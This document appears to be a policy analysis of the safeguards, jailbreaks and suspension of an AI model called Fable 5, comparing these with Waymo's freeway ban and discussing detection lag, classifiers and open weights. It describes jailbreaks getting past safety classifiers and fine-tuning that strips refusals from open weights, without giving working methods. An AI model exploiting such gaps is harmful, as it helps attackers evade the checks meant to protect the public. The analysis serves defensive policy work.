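### Misuse that takes months to find

The people who found the first Fable 5 jailbreaks had reasons to report them. 0DIN wanted customers, Pliny wanted an audience, and Amazon wanted to protect its systems and perhaps its investment. None of them was trying to keep a working exploit secret to use in a crime. We can therefore learn from the early claims how quickly friendly or attention-seeking people find weaknesses, but very little about what hostile users are doing.

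Organised misusers can start just as quickly. MiniMax allegedly began copying a new Claude model within a day of its release, which Anthropic could time because it was already watching MiniMax. Misuse can last much longer when the developer doesn't know about the group behind it, as happened with the AkiraBot spam. Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 describes a Chinese group that used Claude over nine months against Vietnamese targets, including telecommunications companies and government databases.

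These lags come only from misuse that somebody eventually found. Undetected misuse may have lasted longer, so the typical lag could be longer than in the known cases.

A quiet first month can therefore be misleading. Suppose a group starts misusing a model on release day, and the developer has the same chance of noticing it each day and takes 120 days on average to do so. The chance that the developer notices nothing in the first 30 days is exp(−30/120), or about 78%. If ten such groups were active and each was detected independently, the chance of noticing none of them in that time would be exp(−10 × 30/120), or about 8%. A month without detections would be fairly good evidence against ten groups but very weak evidence against one, and a single group could cause a catastrophe if that were its aim.

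The developer also needs records that go back far enough. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Fable 5, partly to investigate jailbreaks. If it discovered a group's four-month campaign and had kept only the last 30 days of data, it could see the group's recent activity but might be unable to tell when the campaign began or who was harmed first.

A warning helps only if the developer acts on it. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it could produce instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave say that Google, Meta and xAI don't accept jailbreaks in their programmes for reporting security flaws. Anthropic now has an open reporting channel for hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5, which it set up after the suspension. Better channels could help developers learn sooner about jailbreaks from friendly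 researchers, but they would do less about criminals, who don't send reports.

### How ordinary software compares

In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010), Sandy Clark and three colleagues studied popular operating systems, browsers and server programs. For each version, they compared the time from release to the first disclosed security flaw with the time from the first flaw to the second. The first wait was longer in 431 of 700 releases (62%), though it should usually be shorter if people simply find the easiest flaws first. Clark and her colleagues called this early quiet period a honeymoon, and it typically lasted months.

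They concluded that the length of the honeymoon depended mainly on how familiar attackers were with the system, and less on the quality of the software. Attackers need time to learn how a new program works, but they need less if it reuses code they have already studied in earlier versions.

This may explain why claimed jailbreaks of AI models appear so fast. Anyone who can write a sentence already knows how to use a new chatbot, and jailbreaks that worked on older models play much the same role as old code. A developer that retrains its safeguards against every published jailbreak might get a short honeymoon. The fall from 91 known jailbreaks to 11 suggests that Anthropic had done some of this retraining, but because 11 were claimed to work on the first day, Fable 5 had no honeymoon before the first claimed jailbreaks.

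But this comparison exaggerates the difference. A flaw in ordinary software usually enters a public database only after someone has documented it, whereas anyone can claim a jailbreak with just a screenshot. Comparing disclosed software flaws with confirmed serious jailbreaks would be fairer. By that measure, Fable 5 may well have gone weeks without a serious jailbreak, since neither Anthropic's testers nor FAR.AI had found a universal one by mid-July.

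The software dates record when someone disclosed a flaw, but an attacker could have found it earlier and kept quiet. A long honeymoon could therefore mean that nobody had found a flaw, or that attackers were already exploiting one they hadn't disclosed.

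## What should a decision to widen access measure when the danger is misuse?

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways in November 2026. Five months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Fable 5 after a US government order. Both decisions reversed an expansion. Waymo's failures appeared in ordinary driving, but Amazon's researchers found Fable 5's failures by probing its safeguards.

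### Construction zones and a jailbreak

The DMV banned Waymo's autonomous vehicles from California freeways on 11 November, after two incidents. On 5 November three Waymos entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In a statement quoted in MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the DMV blamed "recurring incursions" by Waymo's vehicles "into active construction zones". Waymo says the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

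Waymo's cars had already driven into freeway construction zones at least 13 times in April and May, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). Waymo suspended freeway trips, recalled the software and resumed the trips in late July after an update. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), published by NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, the company says the software could fail to recognise a construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. The update evidently didn't solve the problem, since cars were entering closed lanes again by November.

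Nobody caused these failures on purpose. They happened because the cars passed many construction sites, so more driving revealed more failures. Waymo's crash record gave no warning of them. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes per million miles were falling, and Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that it has 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. So a regulator needs to look at more than crashes even when no one is hostile.

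More driving can also show whether the next fix works. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Each construction site these cars pass is a fair test of the software.

To find out whether Amazon's technique unlocked dangerous hacking abilities in Fable 5, somebody skilled had to try to unlock them. More ordinary use would have done much less to settle the argument, because a million extra people asking for recipes and help with spreadsheets wouldn't have shown whether the technique worked.

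### What a company must show to get a robotaxi permit

Under the rules that California adopted in April 2026, a company first tests with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies to offer a commercial service. It must complete 50,000 miles at each testing phase, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The full rules are in the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. For a driverless taxi, the application must include:

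- the number of miles driven without human control
- the past year's collision reports
- hard-braking events over the same period
- times when a car became immobilised
- a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe

A company that already has a permit and wants to change its operating conditions must test for another 25,000 miles and update its safety case. Expansion can also require approval from the Public Utilities Commission, which had to approve an updated passenger safety plan for Waymo's August expansion, according to CPUC (2026).

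A test of 50,000 miles is good at finding common failures but will usually miss rare ones. If a car completes it without a particular failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure happens less than about once in 17,000 miles. Waymo's fleet probably drove about 35 million miles in April and May, which works out to one known construction-zone incident per 2.7 million miles. At that rate, the test would have about a 2% chance of revealing the problem. If only a tenth of the fleet's miles were on freeways, a test entirely on freeways would have about a 17% chance.

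The DMV therefore relies on reports from the commercial service to catch what testing missed. It can respond by limiting how many cars a company runs, or where, how fast and in what weather they drive. It can also suspend a permit immediately, as it did with Cruise in October 2023 (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023).

A clean record from a stage limited to trusted users would be very weak evidence about misuse of an AI model. Suppose a developer reported 50 million harmless conversations from that stage. If none of the users had tried to commit fraud, the record would look the same whether the safeguards against fraud were excellent or missing. A robotaxi company can't as easily avoid testing its cars in construction zones, because they are part of the roads the cars use.

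California's rules also handle attacks on robotaxis differently from crashes. The company must certify that its vehicles meet industry standards for resisting, detecting and responding to cyber-attacks, and its safety case must cover cybersecurity. It doesn't have to drive a set number of miles without a hack, which would prove little because there may have been no attempts. The reports of immobilised cars might include some that people stopped with traffic cones, but they wouldn't show how well the fleet's software would withstand a skilled attacker.

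### Better evidence about misuse

A developer deciding whether to widen access would learn more from measuring how much effort a jailbreak takes, how long it takes to detect and fix one, and how well the developer can withdraw access. This list is an inference from the cases in 2026, though others have proposed or used parts of it. The safety case by Clymer and his co-authors starts from how much effort safeguards require of an attacker and assumes quick fixes. AISI times its own jailbreaks, and FAR.AI estimates what they cost. Anthropic's draft severity scale includes how hard a jailbreak is to find and use.

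Before widening access, a developer should compare the effort a jailbreak takes with what an attacker stands to gain from each kind of misuse. A jailbreak that costs $14,000 to find would deter someone planning a $500 fraud, but not a gang that expects to steal millions.

How much harm follows then depends on how long the jailbreak keeps working. Suppose people use it u times a day, the developer takes L days to notice and F days to fix it. The total number of uses is then:

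uses = u × (L + F)

If a jailbreak is used 200 times a day, a developer that takes 120 days to notice it and one day to fix it allows 24,200 uses. A developer that notices after one day and takes 19 days to fix it allows 4,000. The first developer would gain almost nothing by fixing it faster, but could roughly halve the uses by noticing in 60 days. Use would probably rise as the jailbreak spread, which makes early detection even more valuable.

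Developers could estimate detection lag before a broad release by planting fake misusers. Testers would open accounts and carry out harmless imitations of fraud or hacking without telling the monitoring team. If the team found 15 of 20 planted accounts within a week, its detection rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 51% to 91%. The main weakness is that the testers would have to imagine how criminals behave, and real criminals might be more careful or do something nobody had thought of.

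The time to fix should include the time needed to check that the fix works. Waymo kept its cars off freeways for about two months, but they entered closed lanes again a little over three months after returning. Anthropic reports that its new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. If each retry had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that even the rare successes don't give enough detail to help an attacker, and a long run of blocked requests could lead to a ban. But the 99% figure applies to one known technique. A better test would give skilled attackers a fixed number of hours to find variations of that technique.

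Withdrawing access can be quick for both kinds of product. California now requires a robotaxi company to direct its fleet out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message. Anthropic shut down Fable 5 within hours of the government's order, but had to cut off everyone because it couldn't single out foreign users. A developer should know whether it can withdraw access from one group, or switch off one ability, without shutting down the whole service.

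Withdrawing access also stops some kinds of harm better than others. Taking robotaxis off freeways stops them from causing crashes there. But a hacker who has obtained working attack code can still use it after losing access to the model. A fraudster who needs the model to write to thousands of victims each day would have to find a replacement. A developer can therefore take more risk with misuse that needs continuing access than with misuse that needs only one good answer.

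### Safeguards and their costs

Anthropic gave the same underlying model two sets of safeguards. Fable 5 has stronger ones because anyone can use it, while a small number of trusted organisations get Mythos 5 for defensive work. This lets Anthropic sell the model's other abilities to the public without offering its full hacking ability. But Fable 5 still has that ability, so a sufficiently powerful jailbreak could make it available to anyone. In the month before launch, Anthropic also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

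The classifiers have to sort requests that often look alike. Much security work is *dual use*, meaning that it can help both attackers and defenders. Anthropic describes four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a water supply | Block every request |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a client's systems to test them, writing exploits | Block requests for now |
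| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow requests, with some false alarms |

Anthropic blocks some harmless and low-risk requests as a precaution, and calls these the *safety margin*. The margin offers some protection against jailbreaks, because someone who gets slightly past the classifier will probably reach only material that was safe anyway. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and said at the end of June that every jailbreak reported so far was in the minor category.

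This protection mostly blocks innocent users, because there are so many more of them. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are harmful, and that a classifier blocks 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. It would block 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1 in 100 blocked requests would be harmful. These numbers are invented, but the same thing happens whenever misuse is rare.

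Anthropic admits that the classifier it added after Amazon's report made this problem worse. When the classifier blocks a Fable 5 user's request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The older model's answer may be good enough for a simple bug, but relying on it defeats the purpose of paying for a stronger model.

Developers can adjust their safeguards after launch to block fewer harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company has updated its biology classifier so that it blocks far fewer of these requests than at launch. Ordinary users can help, because their complaints and blocked requests show where the safeguards block too much. But the developer still needs skilled attackers to check that the looser safeguards don't let dangerous requests through.

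Anthropic's hacking classifiers also exclude fraud and scams that don't involve hacking, though Anthropic says that separate classifiers cover some of the excluded topics. An excellent result on hacking tests is therefore no evidence that Fable 5 resists fraudsters.

Keeping conversations for 30 days helps Anthropic investigate jailbreaks but creates a store of private material that someone could steal. A hospital or law firm might prefer a model whose developer deletes conversations immediately. Keeping them for longer than 30 days would help investigators trace slow misuse but would reduce privacy further.

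Programmes such as Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak use vetting to help tell legitimate users from malicious ones, which classifiers can't do well. A professional tester and a criminal may both ask how to break into the same server, but only the tester has the owner's permission. Anthropic says it expects to block high-risk work on Fable 5 until it can better limit access to people it knows are legitimate. But vetting takes time and probably favours large companies over volunteers who maintain widely used free software. People who haven't been vetted can also gain access, as the Mythos Preview breach showed.

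A bounty channel lets people outside these programmes report what they find. Anthropic opened one through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, and is creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Sorting serious reports from trivial ones could take a lot of work when hundreds of people are trying to get a chatbot to misbehave.

### Who has to prove what?

Security professionals have a good case that restrictions hurt them. Katie Moussouris, who reviewed Amazon's paper, argued that the Fable 5 order harmed American cyber defence. Even when Fable 5 is available, its classifiers block work that testers do every day for paying clients. Criminals can switch to a less protected model or use stolen access, while a bank's security team may have to use only the models the bank approves.

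How much defenders lose from restricted access depends on which other models they can use. Members of Glasswing can use Mythos 5, and other Fable 5 customers can still get help from Opus 4.8. The people most likely to suffer are defenders outside the vetted programmes who need abilities only the strongest models have. They may be protecting a small hospital or a town's water system, so it would be wrong to treat their loss as minor.

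Officials don't want to learn after a release that the public has a cyberweapon. Anthropic has promised US agencies early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. The agencies will be able to test both the model and its safeguards before broad release, and Anthropic will notify them of significant jailbreaks. This should help, especially if the agencies' red-teamers are as good as AISI's, but testing can't prove that no jailbreak exists.

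Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any AI model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop all releases. AISI's record of jailbreaks strongly supports the first claim, so a rule against releasing any model that can be jailbroken would amount to a ban on new models.

But governments could set demanding rules without requiring perfection. They could require a developer to show that professional attackers need at least a stated number of hours to unlock a dangerous ability, that it catches most testers posing as misusers within a stated time, and that it has practised withdrawing access. They could also prohibit release while a known jailbreak that gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere remains unfixed. Developers would argue about the numbers, but these rules wouldn't stop every release. Anthropic itself says it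 wants strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers.

California's treatment of Waymo shows how a regulator can restrict a service without shutting it down. The DMV still lets Waymo drive on ordinary streets, and the company says it provides over half a million trips a week. The DMV also said it needs evidence that the cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. An AI regulator could similarly restrict a model's hacking abilities and specify what test results would justify lifting the restriction.

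The DMV has the easier job, though, because its inspectors know what a construction zone looks like, and construction zones don't change in response to a Waymo passing its test. An attacker can study a new safeguard and try something else, so an AI developer would have to repeat its tests even after passing them.

### Why a developer can't recall open weights

A developer can fix a model or withdraw access to it as long as the model runs on the developer's own computers. Some developers publish their models' weights instead. Someone who downloads the weights can leave out the safety classifier, which is usually a separate program, and can train the model further until it stops refusing harmful requests.

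The developer can't see what people do with their copies of the model, so it can't control the detection lag. It can publish a safer version, but people who want the dangerous one have no reason to install it. Removing the original file from a website doesn't help once others have copied it. The effort to jailbreak becomes the effort to remove the model's trained refusals, and one person can do that and share the result.

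A decision to publish weights should therefore rest mainly on what the model can do without safeguards. The developer can test this by training a copy to comply with every request and then asking experts to misuse it. That gives an estimate of the damage possible at the time of the test, but new tools and techniques may later make the same model more dangerous, and the developer would be unable to withdraw the published weights.

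Staged release helps less with an open model than with a hosted one. OpenAI published GPT-2 from the smallest version to the largest, so it could have withheld the next version, but it had no way to recall those people had already downloaded. A developer can also offer a model on its own computers first and publish the weights later. This keeps the first stage reversible unless the weights leak early, as Stable Diffusion's did in 2022. But during that stage the developer would see only how people misuse the model with safeguards in place, and people can remove those safeguards once they have the weights.

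Open weights have advantages for defenders. A hospital can run an open model without sending its data to anyone, and researchers can examine it in more detail. Security teams outside the United States lost access to Fable 5 overnight because of an American order. Nobody could have taken away a model they had already downloaded, but the same is true for attackers.

Open models also limit what a government can achieve by withdrawing a closed one. In Anthropic's tests, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 matched what Amazon's report showed Fable 5 doing. If Moonshot published that model's weights, as it did with the original Kimi K2, anyone could have kept using those abilities while Fable 5 was suspended.
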